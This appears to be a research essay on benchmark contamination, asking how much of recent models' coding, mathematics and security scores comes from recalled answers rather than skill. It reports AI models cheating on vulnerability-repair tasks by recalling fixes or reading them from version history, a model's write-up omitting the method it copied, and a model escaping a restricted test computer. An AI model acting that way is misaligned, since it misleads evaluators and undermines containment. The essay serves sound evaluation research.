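The objection still holds with other numbers. Suppose an older model solves 400 of 500 problems, and a newer one solves the same 400 plus 50 that it recalls. The detector flags 20 of the 50 recalled problems and wrongly flags 45 others, including 40 that both models solved. Removing the flagged problems cuts the benchmark by 13%, to 435 problems. The older model solves 360 of these (82.8%) and the newer one 390 (89.7%), so the lead shrinks from 10 points to 6.9. Both the share removed and the drop in the lead fall within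 the ranges that Anthropic reports, even though the entire gain came from recall.

The table gives rough minimums for how much recall the real filter must have missed if recall explains the whole lead. To calculate them, we assume that each benchmark had the largest drop (3.5 points) and the largest share of problems removed (15%).

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Lead | Recalled fixes missed, if recall explains the whole lead |
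|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 points | At least 62% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 points | At least 73% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 points | At least 54% |

Miss rates this high are possible, because comparing texts would have missed most of the functional memorization that Meeus and colleagues found. The auditor can use more judgment than a measure of shared wording, but it also starts by comparing against the text of the gold patch.

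A model can also recall a fix and then edit it. According to a summary on the site Plushcap, the security company Endor Labs noticed this when it tested Claude Opus 5 on a task that required a very specific error message. Endor Labs had missed the recall when it looked only at the final patch. It then began to examine the full edit history, including how closely the first version resembled the known fix and whether the model wrote distinctive strings before it could have seen them.

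The auditor may also miss recall because of its own training. It has to judge what any competent solver would write, using its own expectations as the reference, and Claude has probably seen much of the same public code. A name or comment it remembers may seem more natural to it than to a programmer new to the project, so it may discount real evidence of recall.

Still, recall is unlikely to explain the whole lead on SWE-bench Pro. For that, Mythos Preview would have needed remembered fixes for about a quarter of all the tasks, and the filter would have had to miss nearly three in four of them. It is much harder to rule out that recall explains a third of the lead. Anthropic notes that adding the flagged problems back lowers the older models' scores but not Mythos Preview's, and that this is consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder ones.

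### Support from private and fresh tests

Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview improved on private coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. This could be stronger evidence than the filter, because it doesn't depend on detecting recall. But Anthropic's analysis includes neither the scores on these benchmarks nor the number of tasks in them. If the lead over Opus 4.6 were 20 points on private tasks about as hard as SWE-bench Pro, recall could explain only a small part of the public gain, whereas a 5-point lead would leave most of that gain unexplained.

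The best published support comes from mathematics. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data cutoff, and Anthropic reports that the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three judges were Claude models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no problems in 58 of the 60 solutions. The competition has only six problems, and writing proofs is a different skill from fixing bugs. Still, the result shows that the newer model could improve greatly without access to leaked answers.

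An outside comparison, *How good is Mythos?*, finds that on many good benchmarks Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead of the trend in AI progress. Its largest lead, about three months, was on SWE-bench Pro, though the estimate is uncertain. Recall of public fixes could explain the larger lead there, but so could extra training in programming.

### Calibrating the detector

Anthropic could settle much of this by measuring how often the detector raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases. To measure false alarms, it could run the detector on issues that developers fixed after all of the models had finished training, a control that OpenAI's probe lacked. Any flag on those issues would be a false alarm.

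The number of attempts has to be the same as in the original test, because the filter drops a problem after a single flag. If each of three models makes five attempts, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the filter will drop 14% of the problems even if no model has memorized anything. So the 8 to 15% that Anthropic removed could be mostly memorized problems or mostly false alarms.

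Measuring how much recall the auditor misses requires a model trained on known answers. Developers could collect several hundred fresh issues and train one copy of the model on the gold patches for a random half of them. A second copy would get the same training without those patches. The first copy will solve some issues that the second fails to solve in, say, 20 attempts. Most of those successes must come from the planted answers, and the share of them that the auditor flags is its detection rate. Issues that both copies can solve are less useful, since the first copy may not have needed the planted answer.

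Developers should plant answers in several forms and report a detection rate for each. A model that trained on a patch 100 times will probably reproduce it word for word, which is easy to detect, but in ordinary training a model might see a fix once, in a later version of the file or in a discussion of the bug. Developers could also check whether the auditor's probabilities are calibrated. Of the patches it scores at about 0.7, roughly 70% should come from recall.

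With both error rates, we can estimate how much of a lead comes from recall. Let $s$ be the share of the lead that disappears with the flagged problems, $d$ the share of recalled problems that the filter removes, and $f$ the share of other problems that it removes. The part of the lead that comes from recall is then

$$\rho = \frac{s-f}{d-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. For SWE-bench Pro, the published figures put $s$ at no more than about 27%. If $f$ is 10% and the filter catches 60% of recalled fixes, recall explains at most about a third of the lead. If the filter catches only 30%, the limit rises to 86%. Without a measured detection rate, we can't tell from Anthropic's figures which limit applies.

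### When the answers have already leaked

Anthropic had stronger reasons to suspect contamination for three other benchmarks. CharXiv Reasoning consists of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had removed matching images from the training data, but a search for questions with distinctive answers showed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were still there as text.

Anthropic therefore rewrote 100 items by hand, changing the question or the chart so that the correct answer was different. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. This is fairly good evidence that stored answers contributed little to their scores.

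But models from three companies all improved, which suggests that the altered items are a little easier or clearer, and this could hide a small benefit from recall. With 100 items, a score near 86% also has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A developer could measure how the changes affect difficulty by making the same kinds of changes to charts from papers that appeared after the models were trained.

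This approach didn't work for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions that include images. Anthropic found a large fraction of the images in its training data, mainly from textbooks and homework-help sites. Few of the questions had obvious variants of equal difficulty, and those that did were mostly about charts and figures, so they would not have represented the rest. Anthropic left the benchmark out of its results, which is better than reporting a score nobody can interpret, particularly because it gave the reason. Without an explanation, readers couldn't tell whether a developer had dropped a benchmark because of contamination or to hide a poor score.

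BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and some of its answers have leaked online. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. To estimate how many answers the model had memorized, Anthropic ran it without tools or its usual extended thinking, and it scored 24.0%. Some transcripts from that run were long and showed real deduction from known facts. Anthropic therefore suggests that a better upper bound on memorization is 15.1%, the share of answers that were correct in transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens.

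The figure is useful but not a strict bound. It may be too high, because a model can know an obscure fact from an ordinary web page without having seen the benchmark question. It may also be too low, because some of the long transcripts could end in a remembered answer, and a model that can't recall a leaked answer unaided might recognize it when a search turns up part of it.

We can use it to estimate how many points recall added to the score if we assume, as with altered mathematics problems, that storage and skill are independent. If the model had stored 15.1% of the answers, it would have scored about 84.6% without them, so recall would have added 2.3 points. If it had stored 24.0%, recall would have added 4.1 points. Both amounts are small compared with the score, but Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by only 3.2 points. To tell whether recall explains that gain, we would need Opus 4.6's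 score without tools, which Anthropic doesn't report.

### How reporting changed during 2026

Anthropic's later system cards rely more on new tests and less on screening old ones. The Claude Opus 4.5 card, which the Mythos Preview card cites for its full method, had a section on how Anthropic removes benchmark material from training data. Three later cards have no section on contamination: the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

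| Models | Date | Section on contamination | Examples of fresh, private or newly written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Yes | 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | No | The same competition; research mathematics from March and April 2026 |
| Opus 5 | July | No | 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad; 113 coding tasks written from scratch |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | No | The same coding tasks; 120 private legal tasks |

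The old coding benchmarks remained in use. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February, but in July Anthropic reported 96.0% on it for Opus 5, without a filtered score. By September, Anthropic had also dropped SWE-bench Verified, but it still reported 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro for Fable 5.1, again without a filtered score.

Anthropic also changed its description of SWE-bench Pro. In April, it wrote that the correct answers had not leaked publicly, a few pages after reporting signs of memorization on the benchmark. In July, it wrote that leakage was "reduced", and its September description doesn't mention leakage.

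The coding tasks written from scratch form a benchmark called DeepSWE. Anthropic lists Opus 5 at 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 72.7% and Opus 5 scores 68.8%. If the Claude models remembered more of the public fixes, we would expect their advantage to vanish on new tasks. But the benchmarks also differ in other ways. OpenAI judged many SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken, and Anthropic reports that DeepSWE's hidden tests reject some valid solutions.

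Tests built from recent material also need to be checked for leaks into training data. ArXivMath takes research-level problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Opus 5 scored 90.8% on 49 problems from June 2026, which were new to it because its knowledge ended in May. Mythos 5.1, whose knowledge extends into June, scored 91.3% on the same problems. Anthropic says that some of the abstracts may have been in Mythos 5.1's training data and that it did not check. The similar scores suggest that any leak made little difference, though Opus 5's score was already so high that there was little room for improvement.

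A private test set avoids this problem as long as it stays private. Fable 5.1 completed 19.1% of a public set of legal tasks and 16.7% of the private set, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs. With only 120 private tasks, that difference is well within chance, and it may also reflect the different software and effort settings Anthropic used for the public set. The model met a slightly larger share of the individual grading criteria on the private tasks. These results therefore give no sign that public exposure raised the score much.

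Outside testers have continued to look for recall in older tasks. Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerabilities, and the model scored 59.8% for functional solutions and 19.0% for secure ones (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work* reports that Endor Labs confirmed 38 cases of cheating, almost all of them memorized fixes.

For Opus 5, Endor Labs used its stricter check of the editing history and removed four successes that no other system had matched. Plushcap reports that the model stayed ahead of the competitors Endor Labs had rechecked. Endor Labs recommends publishing scores both with and without the memorized solutions, and rechecking old results when detection improves. Anthropic's April graph showed both scores for its own models. Developers would do well to publish both routinely for any public benchmark they still report.

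### What a capability claim should state

A developer should name the kind of task narrowly when claiming a gain. SWE-bench Verified can support the claim that a model "fixes bugs in well-known open-source Python projects", but not that it "is better at programming", which also covers private code the model has never seen. The developer should also report how exposed each compared model was to the test items, since a newer model has usually had more chances to see them. It should at least give the dates when the items were published and when each model's training data ended, and it can add how many of the questions and answers it found in the training data.

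The method and its error rate belong next to the score. An invented example might read:

> On 500 public bug fixes, all available before either model finished training, the new model solved 90% and the old one 80%. We removed every problem on which our detector flagged either model. In tests, this filter caught 60% of the problems that models had solved only from planted answers, and wrongly removed 10% of fresh problems. We estimate that recall explains 2 points of the 10-point gain. On 300 issues from the same projects, filed after training ended, the new model solved 61% and the old one 52%.

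A reader can check the estimate, or redo it with a lower detection rate. If the filter caught only 30% of such problems, the same result would imply that recall explains 5 of the 10 points. A developer that hasn't measured the detection rate should say so and give the range of rates for which its conclusion holds.

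## Do solutions to open problems rule out recall?

A developer doesn't need these corrections for a problem that nobody had solved. If no solution existed, the model can't have stored one, so a correct solution shows competence whatever was in the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, rely on this argument for a benchmark consisting only of open mathematics problems. The logic is sound, but someone has to establish that no solution existed, and many supposedly open problems had already been solved.

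### Problems that were only listed as open

The mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions in his papers and letters. In 2023, Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), "open" there roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

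In 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one of these problems into ChatGPT, which found a paper that already contained the answer. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find old solutions to nine more. Sellke accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". But in October Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had only found references. Weil then deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

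Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. The claim that it presented them as its own seems wrong, at least for Sawhney's problem, because ChatGPT had told him about the reference. If the model found the papers by searching the web, it didn't recall the answers, and they aren't evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything, though a good literature search is useful.

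Two months later, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had a similar disappointment while using GPT-5.2 to attempt batches of open problems. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which he called, to the best of their knowledge, the first Erdős problem a language model had resolved autonomously before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). This case is closer to recall because the model produced a proof, not just a reference, and its training data may well have included the 1977 paper or something based on it.

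### Separating old solutions from new ones

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. Feng and colleagues were able to grade 200 of its candidate solutions as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed, and another 50 correct only for a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended. They sorted the remaining 13 into four categories:

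| Category | Problems | Could the model have recalled the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Literature identification: the agent found that a published solution existed | 5 | Yes, or it could have looked it up |
| Independent rediscovery: the agent wrote a solution, and people later found one in the literature | 3 | Yes |
| Partial solution: the agent was apparently first to solve one part of a problem | 3 | Only if an earlier solution remains undiscovered |
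| Autonomous resolution: the agent was apparently first to solve the whole problem | 2 | Only if an earlier solution remains undiscovered |

For the three rediscoveries, the researchers read the agent's logs to check that it hadn't directly copied the published solutions. But the logs don't record what the model absorbed during training, and Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces published work without attribution. One of the three, problem 397, is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with another AI system, later found the same simple counterexample as the agent. Both models could have remembered it from the olympiad question, or it could be one that many good solvers would find.

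The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the researchers searched the literature and consulted outside experts. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so one more has apparently moved from new to old. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They find it highly plausible that people had already discovered the remaining solutions too, but never published them because they seemed unimportant. That would matter less for recall than for deciding who deserves credit, because a model can't have trained on a proof that nobody wrote down.

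By the original count, eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The share can be this high even when few problems on the full list have existing solutions. Suppose 1,000 problems are listed as open, but 20 of them have forgotten solutions in a model's training data. If the model reproduces half of those solutions and can solve 1% of the other 980 problems, it will have about 20 successes. About half of them will be recall, even though 98% of the listed problems really were open. Because problems with existing solutions can be overrepresented among a model's successes, each success needs its own literature search. Feng and colleagues found this search harder than checking the mathematics.

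People now try to keep these cases apart in public records. The mathematician Terence Tao created a wiki that tracks AI contributions to the problems. Citing the wiki, Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by searching the literature. At about the same time, Feng and colleagues listed eight problems that language models had fully solved on their own and three that they had solved in part. By August, Bloom's website listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open, but the solved count includes problems that people solved without AI.

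Even those eight solutions differ in how much they draw on earlier work. Barreto, who contributed to four of them, stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. For problem 281, an old solution turned up after the announcement, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao considered the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones. Because the proofs differ, the model may have worked out its answer rather than recalled the existing one.

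### Problems that many people had tried to solve

The premise is much safer for a famous problem, because a published solution would almost certainly have been noticed. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed it, so a model that simply followed the literature would have tried to prove it. The counterexample used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

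The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an even clearer case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. He released the proof in Lean, and independent checks confirmed it (Radar Digital, *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean*, 2026). The code ran to 17 million lines. Mathematicians had been attempting a proof for more than a century and a half, so we can confidently rule out a finished one that everyone had overlooked.

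Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic reported that Claude's attempt in August failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound. The November proof therefore shows what Claude can do with an expert who knows the problem well. To assess the model alone, one would need to know which ideas came from Alpöge.

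The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October needed less help. The hypothesis held that, for some constant $\delta > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis by finding faster algorithms. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026).

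*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI released its result, so Claude can't have learned the algorithm from the release. Researchers had also based many results on the exponential time hypothesis, which rules out such an algorithm, so the literature gave a model little reason to expect one.

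If a solution is new, a model can't have recalled it whole, but it may still have remembered most of the ideas. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he had made with Alpöge. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Papers from such a program can take a person or a model much of the way to a solution, even if none of the papers contains it.

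Adamczewski and Bloom make the same point about open problems in general, since even a famous one may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. They cite Tao's view of contamination as a spectrum, from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in ways that amount to real research. Mathematicians also combine known techniques, so solutions found this way show no less competence, but solutions to open problems vary widely in originality.

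### Tests with answers the models had not seen

When a model fails to solve an open problem, the result is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the problem was feasible to solve. Researchers can avoid this by using problems whose solutions they have found but not published. The First Proof project, which posted its first questions in February 2026, collects problems that arose in mathematicians' own research and have short, unpublished proofs.

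In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This is good evidence that the systems can do research-level mathematics without access to the answers. But the figure combines the results of all four systems, so any one of them may have done considerably worse. An unpublished proof can also resemble a published proof of something else. The referees could partly check for this because they assessed novelty and citations as well as correctness.

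Epoch AI tried something similar with machine learning, using an answer that was public but too recent for the models to have trained on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a new way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

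GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the starting method, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method also slowed training, and some of the improvement came from repeating nearly identical runs until one did well by chance. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The write-ups barely acknowledged the existing work that the models' reasoning showed they had drawn on, so researchers can't rely on a model's account of where its idea came from.

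While Epoch AI was finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both models showed signs of having memorized the paper's details. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO", which it had no reason to do unless it already knew the method. Similarly, GPT-5.2 had no obvious source for `edit_only` except prior knowledge. Astra then built its own method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO and got the highest score, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly.

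This made the test a poor measure of invention. Sol and Fable 5 had to think of a good idea and then make it work, while the newer models could start with an idea already shown to work. Astra's higher score could come from remembering SDPO, from being better at research, or both. Owen and Bye attribute it mostly to memorization. To compare the models fairly, Epoch AI would need a newer method that none of them had seen.

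The spoiled runs are still useful because Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match SDPO even with that advantage. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Knowing the idea was not enough, because the models lacked the skill to carry it out. Giving a model the answer is a useful addition to any contamination study because it shows roughly how much remembering the answer could have helped.

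*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more case studies, which took their research questions from unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

### How often models succeed, and on what

Solving an open problem shows that a model has a capability, but not how reliable it is. People announce successes and rarely failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the announcements, as Tao points out in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite. The Decoder describes a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, of which one to two percent succeeded.

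Reported counts of solved problems also need checking. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine were formal statements from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously settled only four of those problems.

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark fixes the list of problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered difficult and important, and each model got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 to spend. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. With 68 problems, a model that solved none could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%.

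Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and it solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved one in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts. All 172 attempts on the remaining 63 problems failed. These figures may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it had to write every proof in Lean. OpenAI's unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

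Human help can also make a model look more reliable than it is, but how much it does so varies greatly between results. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price got the solution to a 60-year-old Erdős problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. He has no advanced training in mathematics, so his mathematical guidance can hardly explain that success. For many other results, nobody has published the prompts.

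Success in one field is also weak evidence about another. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics. In July 2026, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. But the same model failed to improve on the starting method in Epoch AI's training task.

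A model can help to solve an open problem and still recall an old answer when it has one, so a new theorem can't settle how much of an ordinary benchmark score comes from recall. In other tests, Fable 5 reproduced most of an existing codebase and many security fixes from memory. In the formula for altered problems, $c$ is the share of problems that a model can solve without stored answers, and $m$ is the share of a benchmark's answers that the model has stored. Success on open problems is evidence about $c$, at least for similar kinds of problem, but not about $m$.

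## Does it matter whether a dangerous skill is remembered or worked out?

If a model recalls fixes from its training data, its coding score is misleading because most users need help with new code. In a risk assessment, though, recall can be dangerous in itself. If a model can recite published information that helps someone do serious harm, that person gets the same help whether or not the model could have worked the information out.

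How much the model adds depends on what the person could have found without it. Supplying a fact from the first page of search results adds almost nothing, while supplying one that takes weeks of reading to piece together may add a lot. If the harm requires something new, only the model's competence matters, because there is no text for it to recall.

| What the attacker needs | Is recall enough? | Fair comparison |
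|---|---|---|
| Published information | Often | The same person with a search engine |
| A way to use a known flaw in software that nobody has updated | Sometimes | The same person with public reports and tools |
| A flaw or design that nobody has described | No | What experts can do without the model |

An assessor who confuses recall with competence might conclude from a high score on published software flaws that a model can break into well-maintained systems. Or they might find that a model remembered most of its correct answers, discard those answers, and call the model harmless, even though it would give the same answers to anyone who asked.

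Anthropic makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold for known weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. Its threshold for new weapons covers models that could help teams with expert backing cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes. Anthropic treats the ability to pull together published information as necessary for crossing the first threshold but not sufficient for crossing the second.

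Experts rated Claude Mythos Preview's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The median was 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. They found the model good at combining literature from different fields and weak at producing new ideas. Because the scale measures help beyond textbooks or a simple web search, the experts could judge the added danger without knowing what the model had memorized.

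Anthropic also directly compared Mythos Preview with internet search. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult but published virology procedure. Six had only the internet, and twelve had the model. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The plans written with the model had 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the internet-only plans but well above the 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable. Nobody produced a complete plan, so access to published information, whether in a model's memory or online, was evidently not enough to write one.

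Such small trials are noisy. In earlier groups, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors and people using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, though the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day.

### Known and unknown software flaws

Many security tests use *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find a secret string, the flag. People often publish solutions once a competition ends. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set from past competitions, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Another test, CyberGym, uses 1,507 flaws that developers had already fixed. The model gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of these tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

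It is unclear how much recall contributes to such scores. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered three older models in five live competitions, where no solutions existed yet. The models solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of a set from past competitions, but the live challenges may simply have been harder.

Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the old challenges, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute much of the original success to contamination. If we treat the two runs as independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, and nobody knows whether a model can ignore what it remembers when told to.

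Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, compared success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended:

| Model | Flaws disclosed before | Flaws disclosed after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

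None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the later flaws. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect of recall, but the later groups are small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true rate on later flaws could be from about 7% to 21%, so recall might still have added several points to its score on earlier flaws.

The comparison also gets harder with each new model. CyberGym's flaws date from 2017 to April 2025, so probably few or none are new to a model from 2026, and Anthropic gives only an overall score for Mythos Preview. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 results on later flaws in each of its settings, but these came from testing several models on only three flaws. The paper doesn't report a combined success rate because that would have counted the same flaws repeatedly.

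Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Much of the improvement came from four benchmarks. Three of them use real past flaws, including one with 405 financial programs that thieves had already exploited, so recall could account for part of the lead. The fourth uses simulated networks from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports "significant improvement" on simulated multi-step attacks. Recall of public flaws is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead.

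Finding a flaw that nobody had reported is better evidence of competence. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current versions of 431 open-source projects and confirmed 25 previously unknown flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. As with open mathematics problems, someone has to check that the discovery is new. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents found real flaws missing from a benchmark's answer key. Some were already public, and the paper counts those separately from the unknown ones. A model may also find that an old fix was incomplete, as happened 18 times with CyberGym, and remembering the original flaw could help with that.

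A model can't recall a flaw that nobody knew about, but it may have found the flaw because more money was spent on searching. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026, when some of those organizations began using Mythos Preview, and to 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that spending on finding flaws also rose sharply at that time, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In the heavily audited program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

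Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in version 147, and models had to turn one of them into a working exploit. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws. This could be a sign of recall, or these flaws may have been the easiest to exploit. When Anthropic removed both and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models by using other flaws, so its skill didn't depend on those two.

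A model that can exploit known software flaws is dangerous even if it can't find new ones, because many organizations are slow to install updates. For an organization that doesn't install them, it matters little whether the model remembers a flaw or discovers it. Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The networks in these tests had outdated programs, configuration errors and reused passwords. The model could also escape from a restricted test computer through known weaknesses, but it found no new way out of one that was fully updated and properly configured.

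### Recall in attacks and in repairs

Researchers can also look at how a model reached each flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. The model had demonstrably carried out an attack in 62 to 87% of the cases where it recovered a flag, depending on the benchmark. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out the flag in 115 of these and recalled it in nine, or less than 1% of the 1,056 flags recovered.

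Reciting a flag is the most obvious form of recall, but a model can also remember a published solution and carry out its steps. That model has still performed a real attack, and Milner and colleagues count it as a genuine solve. This is the right way to count if the concern is known flaws, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a new target.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026), which tests whether models can tell real flaws from false alarms, uses a different check. Three models were given only the file name of each test case, and they guessed at about chance level. So they had not learned which names go with which answers, but they might still have recognized the code.

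The clearest recent evidence of recall comes from repairing flaws. Of the 38 cases of cheating that Endor Labs confirmed in Claude Fable 5's 200 tasks, Compagna attributes 33 to recall from training. In the other five, the model found the fix in the files or the version history. Endor Labs says its test extends SusVibes, a research benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The SusVibes paper, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), found that one agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of tasks but secure code for only 10.5%. This supports Endor Labs' general finding that working code is often insecure, but the counts of cheating and recalled fixes rest on the vendor's own analysis.

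Some of the patches are convincing evidence of recall. One cites the vulnerability's official number, which appears nowhere in the task or the code, and another reproduces 34 lines exactly, including idiosyncratic comments. The judgments that a patch was worked out are less certain. Compagna leans towards treating two patches that closely resemble the published fixes as genuine, partly because the wording differs and partly because the model's reasoning seems to derive them. But different wording is weak evidence against recall, given the functional memorization that Meeus and colleagues found.

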